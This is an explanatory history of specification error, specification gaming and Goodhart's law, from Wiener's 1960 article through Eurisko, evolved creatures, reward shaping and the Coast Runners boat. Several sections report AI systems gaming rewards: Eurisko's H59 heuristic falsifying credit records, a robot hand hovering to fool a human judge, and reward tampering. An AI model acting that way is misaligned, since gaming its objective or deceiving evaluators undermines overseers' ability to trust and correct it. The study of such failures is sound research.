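# Specification Error and Bias as Failures to Match Machine Behaviour to Human Values: A History of the Ideas

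## What it means to tell a machine what is wanted

In machine learning, programmers write a procedure for learning, and the program acquires its behaviour from examples or from trial and error. Someone still has to tell the program what counts as doing well. Since the 1980s researchers have described two ways such systems go wrong. A system may do what its designers asked but not what they wanted, as happened with Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's discovery program of the early 1980s. Or it may treat some groups unfairly, which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined in 1996 as bias in computer systems. Mostly, different people studied the two problems, using different examples and terms. Some later writers hold that both are a single failure to match machine behaviour to human values, and others reject that view.

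The objective is the quantity that a system's makers build or train it to maximise or minimise. The specification is everything that tells the system what its makers want, including the objective, the rules, the examples and any ratings that people give. A specification error is a mismatch between the specification and what the people responsible for it wanted. Much of the difficulty is that what they wanted, unlike the specification, is not written down.

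### How a machine learns from an objective

People often cannot explain how they do the things they do well. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in Fortune, quoted Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT, who said that the basis on which a person sorts patterns is often "too complex to be specified explicitly". In such cases a programmer cannot write down every rule. A learning system needs only examples and a measure of success, so people have to specify what they want through their choice of both.

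In supervised learning, the examples come with answers. An imaginary bank, for example, wants a model to help it decide on loans. For each past loan i, it has the applicant's details, xᵢ, and a label, yᵢ, which is 1 if the borrower fell behind and 0 if not. The model is a formula f with adjustable parameters θ, and it is trained to reproduce the labels. The objective is the average penalty over all n records, L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), where ℓ is small when the prediction is close to the label and large when it is far off. Training gradually changes θ to reduce L. The bank then applies the formula to new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that even here, making few errors on a given set of examples is only a stand-in for being right about any case.

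A reinforcement learning system learns from a number called the reward instead of copying correct answers. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a reward. Training adjusts the system to raise the total reward it can expect, usually written E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the bank uses such a system to reset credit card limits every month, and the reward is the interest and fees the bank collects. If customers who repeatedly exceed their limits bring in the most fees, training will favour limits that cause them to do so.

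### Five steps from purpose to use

The purpose of a loan model affects a borrower only through several steps. People choose an objective to stand for the purpose, then use data or a reward to convey that objective in training. Training produces the model's behaviour, and people then use the output in a particular setting. The result can depart from the purpose at any of these steps.

The bank's managers want to lend to people who will repay, and to refuse as few of those people as they can. They also want to stay within discrimination law and avoid ruining their customers, but nobody mentions these aims because they seem obvious. The managers may also disagree about whether to make fewer loans in order to reduce defaults, which the credit department would accept and the sales department would not. If nobody resolves this disagreement, whoever writes the objective will do so by accident.

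The objective has to be something a computer can calculate, and "good lending" is not. So the analysts choose to predict whether a borrower will fall ninety days behind on payments within two years. This is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. It is reasonable, but it misjudges some borrowers because of how it is defined. A borrower who skips meals to keep up the payments counts as a success, while one who falls behind during an illness and then repays everything with interest counts as a failure.

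The bank's data are also incomplete, because they show whether borrowers repaid but not whether rejected applicants would have. If its officers spent years turning away applicants from one district, the records contain very little about whether people there repay. A better objective, even one with a perfect definition of default, would not supply the missing records.

Training on those data can also produce different models. Suppose the records cover 10,000 loans, 500 of them to recent immigrants, and the training objective imposes a penalty of one point for each wrong prediction. One possible model is wrong about 50 of the immigrants and 950 of the other borrowers, or 10 percent of each group. Another is wrong about 200 of the immigrants (40 percent) and 800 of the others (a little over 8 percent). Both make 1,000 mistakes, so they receive the same score under this objective, although most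 people would call the first model fairer.

Finally, people put the model to use. It outputs a probability, and a manager has to choose the cut-off above which the bank rejects an applicant. Problems can then arise even if nobody changes the model. Another department might start using the score to set interest rates, so applicants with bad scores pay more each month and some fall behind as a result. Or a recession might arrive, so that records from good years no longer describe the people who apply.

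In their brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner divide the same path into three specifications. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, for instance that a robot move a mug quickly without breaking anything. The design specification is the proxy the designer writes, perhaps a penalty for slowness and another for coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the system does once deployed. Comparing the ideal and revealed specifications is a good way to detect that something has gone wrong, but it is less useful for locating the fault, because a bad label and a change in the economy can produce the same gap.

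Rudner and Toner's best real example concerns labels. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired before. In their account, Amazon wanted the tool to favour strong candidates, but it favoured candidates who resembled past hires. Those hires were mostly men, and the model marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.

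Not every harmful system has a specification error. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still do damage if its designer is malicious or indifferent. If the imaginary bank had wanted to keep immigrants out, a model that did so would match the bank's purpose and have no specification error by the definition above, but it would still treat immigrants unfairly.

### Wiener's condition

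The fear that a machine will carry out a badly stated purpose is older than nearly all of this machinery. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had named and largely founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. On 27 December 1959 he lectured in Chicago to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the journal Science published a version of the lecture on 6 May 1960. Later writers commonly treat this article as the start of the subject. One of them, Stuart Russell, used it in making value alignment a research problem.

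Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by attacking the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in, and that people can therefore always step in and change the machine's course. His evidence was a checkers program that IBM had developed. A simple game-playing program, as he described it, scores each legal move by adding up weighted factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games to find the weights that would have corresponded best to winning. After ten to twenty hours of this, Wiener reported, such a program could beat the person who wrote it.

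The machine was still clumsy in the endgame. Wiener attributed this to its using one strategy throughout, even though the relative value of pieces, a good guide on a crowded board, matters less when few pieces remain and the problem is getting into position. A loan model has much the same problem when a recession changes the conditions it was built for.

The checkers example shows that a machine can surprise its maker, but not that the surprise can do harm. It could hardly illustrate a badly stated purpose either, because winning by the rules is the whole purpose of the game. To illustrate these dangers, Wiener turned to machines that did not yet exist. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real wars, because gathering enough experience would probably wipe out humanity first, and weapons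 change so fast that the experience would be out of date anyway. The programmers would have to use a war game instead. If the game's rules for deciding who won differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that achieves "a nominal victory on points" while the country is destroyed.

In his other, more ordinary example, a factory owner has a bottle plant programmed for maximum productivity, and the unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

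Most of Wiener's article is about why people might fail to stop a machine in time, though quotations from it tend to leave this out. Wiener treated human control as feedback: a person acts, sees the result and corrects. The power to correct is not enough if the person sees the result too late. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no sense of position, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, an off switch may work, but if a machine takes in data and acts on them faster than its operators can follow, they may not know until too late that they should have used it.

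The famous sentence therefore applies only when people use a machine with which they cannot efficiently interfere once it has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably. They had then better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Where they can interfere in time, a badly stated purpose does harm only until somebody notices. Whether a machine is too fast depends on how soon people learn what it has done. The bottle factory was slow compared with a computer, but it acted faster than its owner's accounts could show the results. The loan model's results are also slow to appear, since its bad approvals take up to two years to show. Its bad refusals never show, because the bank does not see what the people it turned away would have repaid.

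### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener, whose main example had been Samuel's own checkers program, in Science on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, rare malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe in magic or consider the human will an illusion.

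The clause about subsidiary intentions is meant to cover learning, and it does so fairly well. Samuel had decided that the program should win at checkers, and he had written the rule for adjusting its weights. He could not have predicted the weights, and the program beat him using them, but nobody else was their source. Wiener came close to granting this in *God and Golem, Inc* (preface dated August 1963). He defined learning as adjustment that tends to improve performance by some criterion of merit, and in the checkers case people had chosen the criterion. So Samuel was right about responsibility, and by the same reasoning a bank that refuses a sound applicant cannot blame its model.

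But Samuel's argument does not address the war game. A machine that wins on points and loses the country still fits his description, because its programmers specified victory on points, the policy followed from their rules, and nothing came out that they had not put in. The problem is what they left out of the specification. A specification error is the difference between the intentions people specify, which Samuel was writing about, and the intentions they actually have, which were Wiener's subject.

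Wiener was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because he mixed two different fears, that machines would defy people and that they would obey them too literally. In the 1960 article he also compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and takes seriously the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. He had mixed the two fears since at least 1949, when he drafted an article that the New York Times never ran. In one line, which Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes, he predicts that machines will do what people ask of them and not what people ought to ask. In another, which Vice reprinted, he calls each degree of independence in a machine "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". Arthur Samuel argued only against the fear of defiance.

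Samuel did not soften his position. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and accused those who shared it of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Yet in the same draft he endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of the machine are those of human stupidity and shortcomings given material form. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". The two men hardly disagreed that people would be at fault. Wiener's complaint was instead that human criticism of a machine may have no effect until long after it could have helped.

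Samuel's answer also assumes a programmer whose intentions one could look up. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), which cites Wiener's article, gave reasons to doubt that such a programmer always exists. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, noted that some programs rest on a theory that anyone can inspect. Mathlab, for example, did applied mathematics, so a user who disputed its result had to be disputing the mathematics, programming errors aside. Many of the programs that governments and armies relied on had no such theory. Teams had strung techniques together until the whole thing worked. His examples included target selection in Vietnam and war games at the Pentagon. The imaginary bank has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its managers chose the purpose, its analysts chose the objective, loan officers who may have retired years ago decided which labels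 exist, and another department decided how the score would affect interest rates. The bank is answerable for the result, but the model does not carry out any one programmer's intentions.

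## Systems that satisfy the stated objective and miss its purpose

Wiener imagined a war game that a machine could win with policies nobody would want. In 1981 Eurisko, a discovery program by the Stanford University computer scientist Lenat, won a real war game, though only a title was at stake. In the game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic ships and then fights the other players. Researchers now call what Eurisko did specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Nobody used the phrase in 1981, and Lenat did not think that his fleet showed anything going wrong.

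### Eurisko's fleets

*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, explains that it stored every concept, such as a weapon or a kind of damage, as a record with named entries, including a Worth between 0 and 1,000. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb, were also records, so the program could modify them too. For the game Traveller, Lenat typed in 146 concepts covering the rules, and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that the best design was a fleet of about twenty giant ships.

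Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and formed general rules that would have identified the winner. It used those rules to limit the changes it tried next. For example, when the simulations showed that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. Each morning Lenat went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40. He was the kind of supervisor Wiener had wanted, because he saw what the program had done within about twelve hours and all of it could be reversed.

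The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about fifteen ships in the first exchange of fire and the opponent lost about five, which left 81 against 15, and Eurisko destroyed the rest of the opponent's fleet in four more exchanges.

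Some of the fleet's advantages came from the wording of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the largest power of ten below its current size, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit removed only one person and the ship fought on as before. Most of the ships also carried a single laser, which was useless in combat but absorbed damage because the rules distributed damage unrealistically.

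The fleet also included one tiny ship, so agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it. Before the 1981 final, Lenat told his opponent that if he were losing, he would leave only this ship in the front line, withdraw and repair all the others, and start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered. The organisers then banned repairs and made other changes, but Eurisko won again in 1982, this time with a fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he did not enter.

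Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found loopholes the game's designers had not foreseen, rather than principles of fleet design, and that little of what it found would apply to a real navy. He considered this "not in itself bad", because the goal was to win the tournament. He also counted the game's unreality as an advantage. Any hundred-page model of the world has inaccuracies, and human players tended to miss them because they designed fleets that would make sense in real life. Eurisko had no common sense, so it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like.

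Lenat was less relaxed about a loophole in his own program, Eurisko. One of its first heuristics, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but at first could not see why it was doing so well. Whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found such loopholes hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have reached any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it. Lenat called the episode a bug, while Johnson, writing for general readers, said that the heuristic had "learned how to cheat".

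### Evolved creatures and a circling bicycle

In 1994 Karl Sims, who worked for the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, published an account of breeding virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. Each creature was a set of jointed blocks with a network of simple functions driving the joints. The computer typically tested 300 creatures at a time, for perhaps ten simulated seconds each, and gave each a fitness score. It kept the best fifth and replaced the others with altered copies and crosses of the survivors. In the trials for walking, the score was speed along the ground.

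Much of Sims's scoring rule was designed to stop creatures from scoring well without walking or swimming properly. A creature can gain a lot of speed by falling over, so he let each one collapse before he started measuring. In water, a creature could do well with a single push at the start, so he gave more weight to its speed near the end of the test. He also measured how far it got from its starting point, so that swimming in circles would score lower.

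Sims could not guard against errors in his simulated physics that he did not know about. In some runs, creatures moved forward by hitting themselves with their own paddles, which worked because the simulation handled momentum incorrectly. He warned that evolution would inevitably find any such error, and described the process as a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator. His web page for the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes some "bloopers" that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

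Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a learning program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A program rewarded only on arrival learns very slowly, because at first it almost never arrives. Researchers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), quotes the result of the first experiments. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The program collected rewards on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

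### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Within a year, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a general explanation in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They asked what extra rewards a designer can add without changing which behaviour is best. Russell is the Stuart Russell who later took up Wiener's warning. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Such a process has states s, actions a, a probability of reaching each next state s′ from a given state and action, a reward R(s, a, s′), and the discount γ on later rewards. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in every state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

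Suppose the designer adds a bonus F, so that the program now learns from R + F. The theorem says that if some function Φ gives every state a number such that

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

then every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and the reverse. Φ is called the potential. It works rather like height on a hill, if climbing paid so much per metre and coming down cost the same.

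Klassen illustrates this with a small track. A rider starts at A and can move forward through B, C and D to the goal, or backward along the same points. Each move between points subtracts 1 point, the last move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). To encourage progress, the designer first adds 3 points for each move forward between points, which repeats the mistake made with the bicycle. The designer could instead set potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 at A, B, C and D, and 9 at the goal, and use the formula.

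| Movement | No bonus | Bonus for moving forward only | Bonus from potentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One move forward between points | −1 | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight from A to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the bonus for forward moves only, the rider gains a point by going forward and back again, and can repeat this for as long as the ride lasts. Given enough time, this earns more than the 106 points for going straight to the goal. With the bonus from potentials, the same loop loses 2 points, as it did without any bonus, because the rider gains 3 bonus points going forward and loses them coming back. Every route from A to the goal collects exactly 9 bonus points, so the bonus cannot make one route better than another.

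The same cancellation happens when later rewards count for less. If the rider passes through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(x₀) is left. That term depends on where the ride began, which the policy does not control, so the bonus shifts the total for every policy by the same amount.

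The formal proof applies this idea to Q\*(s, a), the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This quantity satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E is the expected value over possible next states:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. The result is

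Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the bonus F. So Q\* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the problem with the bonus, and must be that problem's own Q\*. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, subtracting it does not change which action is best. Without discounting, the proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state. This assumption fails on the toy track, because a rider could go back and forth for ever, but the sums in the table do not depend on it.

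Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus that does not come from a potential may make a worse policy optimal. Such a bonus may be harmless in a particular case, but designers cannot guarantee this without knowing more about the problem. The one exception is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, which changes only the units. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, later showed that a program given a potential-based bonus makes the same updates throughout learning as one that gets no bonus but starts with estimates set from the potential. The bonus is in effect a first guess about which states are good. A bad guess can waste a lot of training time, but it does not change which policy is best.

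In the theorem, "optimal" means optimal according to the original reward R, which may itself be wrong. If the imaginary bank rewards its system for interest and fees, a well-chosen potential will help the system find the most lucrative credit limits sooner, including any that push customers into debt. A potential would not have helped with Sims's paddles either, because those creatures really were fast by his measure. The theorem fixes one kind of specification error, in which a designer starts with the right reward and spoils it by adding rewards meant to help the system learn.

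### The boat race

In 2016 *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, an OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, described what became the best-known example of the problem. They had trained a program to play Coast Runners, a boat-racing game. The intended goal was to finish the race quickly, but the program also received rewards for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive the boat in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

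*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, attributes the boat's behaviour to shaping that was not based on a potential. That would make it the same mistake as in the bicycle case, eighteen years later. But the diagnosis is right only if finishing the race brings its own reward. In that case the points for hitting blocks are a bonus, and a potential-based bonus would deduct points when the boat went back to where it had been. If those points are the whole reward, there is no correct original reward for the theorem to preserve, and the designers have chosen a bad proxy for racing. They would then need a new objective, because correcting the bonus would not help.

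OpenAI suggested ways to avoid writing the whole objective by hand. People could judge the program's behaviour as it learned, and a very small amount of this feedback might have kept the boat from circling. Or a program could train on many similar games and infer, much as a human player would, that the goal of a race is usually to finish it. OpenAI warned that this inference could also be wrong. Human feedback can also be exploited. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was meant to learn to grasp an object while a person judged its attempts on camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. It had exploited the person's judgment as a measure of success, an instance of what economists call Goodhart's law.

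### From bug to safety problem

By then researchers had been telling such stories for years. In 2018 Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of these stories from people who worked on simulated evolution. They complained that researchers had usually treated the episodes as obstacles rather than as results worth studying. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind kept a broader list, which drew on earlier lists and other researchers' contributions and had around 60 entries by April 2020.

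People have described this behaviour as a bug, as creativity, as a difficulty of design and as a danger, and these descriptions partly overlap in time. Lenat was already using the first two in 1983, when he credited Eurisko with "innovative designs" for its loopholes and called H59 a bug. He chose between them according to whether he wanted the result. Ng and colleagues introduced the idea of a design difficulty. They put "bugs" in quotation marks and showed that some well-known ones came from a bonus the designer had chosen badly. Their theorem let designers understand a puzzling malfunction as a mistake they could learn to avoid.

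Krakovna and colleagues kept the earlier descriptions of the problem and added an argument for treating it as a safety problem. A 2016 research agenda on accidents in machine learning had already listed "reward hacking", gaming by systems trained on a reward, as a problem. Their main example was a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching it. The program earned the reward by turning the red block upside down. In their post, Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the task description, since the learning algorithm had done its job well. A good description would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the block to line up with the blue one.

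If the algorithm is not at fault, improving it will not help and may make things worse. A stronger algorithm is more likely to discover that flipping the block earns reward, while a weak one might miss this and end up doing something closer to stacking. Krakovna and colleagues expected the problem to grow as the technology matured, whereas people who think of these cases as bugs can reasonably expect them to disappear. Developers have since reported reward hacking in language models far more capable than any system on the 2020 list.

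In the post, Krakovna and colleagues also argue that problems seen in simulators can have real-world counterparts. One simulated robot was supposed to walk, but it exploited faulty physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Real ground has no such bug, but they say the underlying mistake was an assumption that the designers did not know they were making. The designers of a traffic system might similarly assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a capable enough system might find one.

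They also worried about systems that interfere with the specification itself, which they call reward tampering. A reward has to be stored somewhere, perhaps on a computer or in a person's preferences, and a system that acts in the real world may be able to reach it. Instead of giving good directions, a traffic system could satisfy its users by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. H59 had come close to this almost forty years earlier, when it falsified the records used to award credit but left the rule for awarding it alone. Lenat's fix was to keep part of the code out of the program's reach, which works only as long as the program cannot find a way to access that part.

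### Whose intention counts

H59 easily fits the 2020 definition. Lenat meant a high Worth to indicate a useful heuristic, and H59 got a high Worth without being useful. Another Eurisko heuristic held that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. It was among the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem. This was a bug but not gaming, because no measure rewarded the heuristic for being wrong.

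The fleets are harder to classify, because the definition depends on an intended outcome and the people involved had different intentions. Lenat intended to win and did, so for him the fleets were a success and the program had no specification error. The organisers presumably wanted a contest between plausible fleets, and were unhappy to see one decided by arithmetic about crew sizes. Judged by their intentions, the same ships satisfied the rules but not the purpose of the contest. A navy that had hired Lenat to design real warships would also have been right to reject them.

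Under the definition, a specification fails if it does not do what its writers wanted, whether or not anyone is to blame. The organisers showed that theirs had failed by rewriting their rules. It seems fair to say that the rules were their responsibility and that Lenat had no duty to play in the spirit they had in mind. A human player took second place in 1981 with a similar, less extreme fleet.

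Krakovna and colleagues partly accept this. They write that gaming is "a good sign" when the aim is to develop a better learning algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to reach an objective, but that it is a problem when the aim is to stack blocks. They compare the flipped block with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped it beat the champion Lee Sedol. That move was just as unexpected, but it was what the designers wanted. They place such solutions on a spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell the good kind from the bad.

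Specification gaming depends on the system's behaviour, its specification and somebody's intentions, so an observer cannot identify it from behaviour alone. Anyone reporting it ought to say whose intentions they mean. This is easy in the Lego block case, but harder when people form their intentions only after they see what the system has done. Lenat had never considered whether he wanted ships with 101 crew members, but he approved of the idea when he found that it worked. If he had disliked it, he might have deleted the heuristic and later called it a bug.

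### What a list of examples can support

A list of 60 examples also doesn't show how often the behaviour happens, because nobody counted the systems that behaved as intended. Sixty cases would be one in ten if researchers had trained 600 systems, but one in 100,000 if they had trained six million. Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless write that such behaviours "are common" and that the list shows "the magnitude of the problem", although it shows how varied the problem is rather than how large.

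The list is not a random sample either. People pass on funny cases, such as the boat going in circles, and forget programs that learned nothing, which makes gaming look more frequent than it is. But the list also leaves out cases that nobody noticed, which makes gaming look less frequent. Lenat caught H59 because its Worth was so high that he investigated. A heuristic that was falsely credited with only one discovery in twenty might have stayed in the program for good. We cannot tell from the list which effect is larger.

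A single well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible, and sixty cases give a designer many mistakes to check for. The bicycle's circles follow from the reward, so a good enough learning program would find them wherever the designer had made the same mistake. But testing the prediction that better algorithms will game more requires measuring how often they do it. The examples come from different tasks, built by different people in different years, so they cannot show what happens when only the algorithm improves. Researchers would have to keep the task and the reward fixed, train weaker and stronger systems on them, and record how much reward each one earns and how often it achieves the intended outcome. Somebody would also have to judge whether the outcome was the intended one, and judges can disagree, as Lenat and the tournament's organisers would have about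 Eurisko's fleets.

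## Measures that fail once they are optimised

Well before machine learning researchers took up the problem, managers, economists and social scientists knew that proxies fail. In the 1970s a management scholar, an economist and a psychologist each described what happens when people use a measure to pay or govern others. Later writers often group these claims under Goodhart's law, though the originals differ.

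### Four claims under one name

Steven Kerr first published his complaint about rewards in 1975. The updated version of his article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), starts from the observation that people and animals find out what brings rewards and then do it, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". If the imaginary bank pays its loan officers for every loan they make and hopes that they will also turn down bad risks, it should expect them to concentrate on making loans. The bank may count those loans accurately and still have no measure of careful lending.

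Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that this is often not folly. Organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals, and some conditions require them to reward one while hoping for the other. The bank might pay for volume because its credit department already acts to restrain it.

Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, claimed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Suppose a central bank finds that spending has always followed the amount of money in one kind of account, and limits those accounts to control spending. Savers move their money elsewhere and go on spending, so the amount in those accounts no longer predicts spending. This happens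 even though nobody cheats or is paid according to the measure.

In 1976 Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use an indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. To illustrate the corruption, he compared Chicago's vote counts with its census. People trusted the census more, even though it had hardly any safeguards and the vote counts had elaborate ones. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs and money, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

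Campbell's clearest case of distortion was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, which paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. In their defence, they said the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test, much as Lenat said his goal was to win the tournament. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

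The version people usually quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997. It leaves out Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more", so it sounds like a law without exceptions. It also covers only the failure of the measure, which can happen without any harm to the thing being measured.

Suppose a school's funding depends on an arithmetic test. If the teachers drop music to make time for arithmetic, Kerr's point holds, but the test may still measure arithmetic well. If a clerk alters the marks, they become unreliable, though the teaching has not changed. If the teachers drill only the questions they expect on the test, marks go up while pupils learn less, and both of Campbell's claims hold. Goodhart's warning would apply to an official who noticed that pupils with high marks later earn more, and tried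 to raise wages by raising marks.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant classified these failures by mechanism, expanding on Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which took many of its examples from basketball. Both works describe someone who wants to achieve a goal G but can only act on a proxy M.

Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person in a crowd is rarely the best player. This is the regressional mechanism: anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. Let the score be the true value plus an independent error, M = G + N, and let G and N both be normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². Then

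E[G | M = m] = m · Cov(G, M) / Var(M) = m · σ² / 2σ² = m/2.

The same answer follows without the formula. G and N have the same distribution, so someone who knows only their sum has no reason to attribute more than half of it to either. On average, a job applicant who scores 4 has a true value of 2 and 2 points of luck.

It still makes sense to choose that applicant over one who scored 3, whose expected true value is 1.5. But if the variance is 1, the applicant with the higher score is better only about 69 percent of the time. With a more accurate test, whose errors had a quarter of the variance of the true values, the expected true value would rise to four-fifths of the score.

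Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact measure can avoid this effect, but *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls it by far the most benign of the four. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends correcting for it with Bayes' rule, which here means halving the score. The effect fits Goodhart's own words poorly, because the rule for predicting G from M does not collapse. The expected true value for a score of 4 is 2, both before and after anyone selects on the score.

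The comforting part of this result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes enormous errors very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the same sum when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge true values. Among the top scores, M and G are then negatively correlated, so a higher score tends to mean a worse case.

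Typing mistakes roughly illustrate how errors can make up most of the top of a list. Suppose 10 of the imaginary bank's 100,000 applicants earn more than 300,000 a year, and one income record in a thousand has an extra zero. If nearly everyone earns at least 30,000, about 100 ordinary earners will appear to earn more than 300,000. About nine in ten of the applicants on the bank's list of high earners will be there by mistake.

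In the extremal mechanism, a proxy fails because optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which anyone checked it. Height predicts basketball ability among people of ordinary build, but strong enough selection for height would pick Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, hitting blocks goes with getting round the course in ordinary racing, but OpenAI's boat was going in circles. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing an option that scores well, but not so well that it differs drastically from anything in the original data.

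The causal mechanism applies when people act on a proxy instead of just selecting by it. Basketball players tend to be tall, but practising basketball does not make anyone taller. Likewise, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that a model of human ratings may score long answers highly because informative answers are often long. Padding an answer does not make it informative. An action can also break a relationship that people had understood correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, and builds so many in one area that they change the wind.

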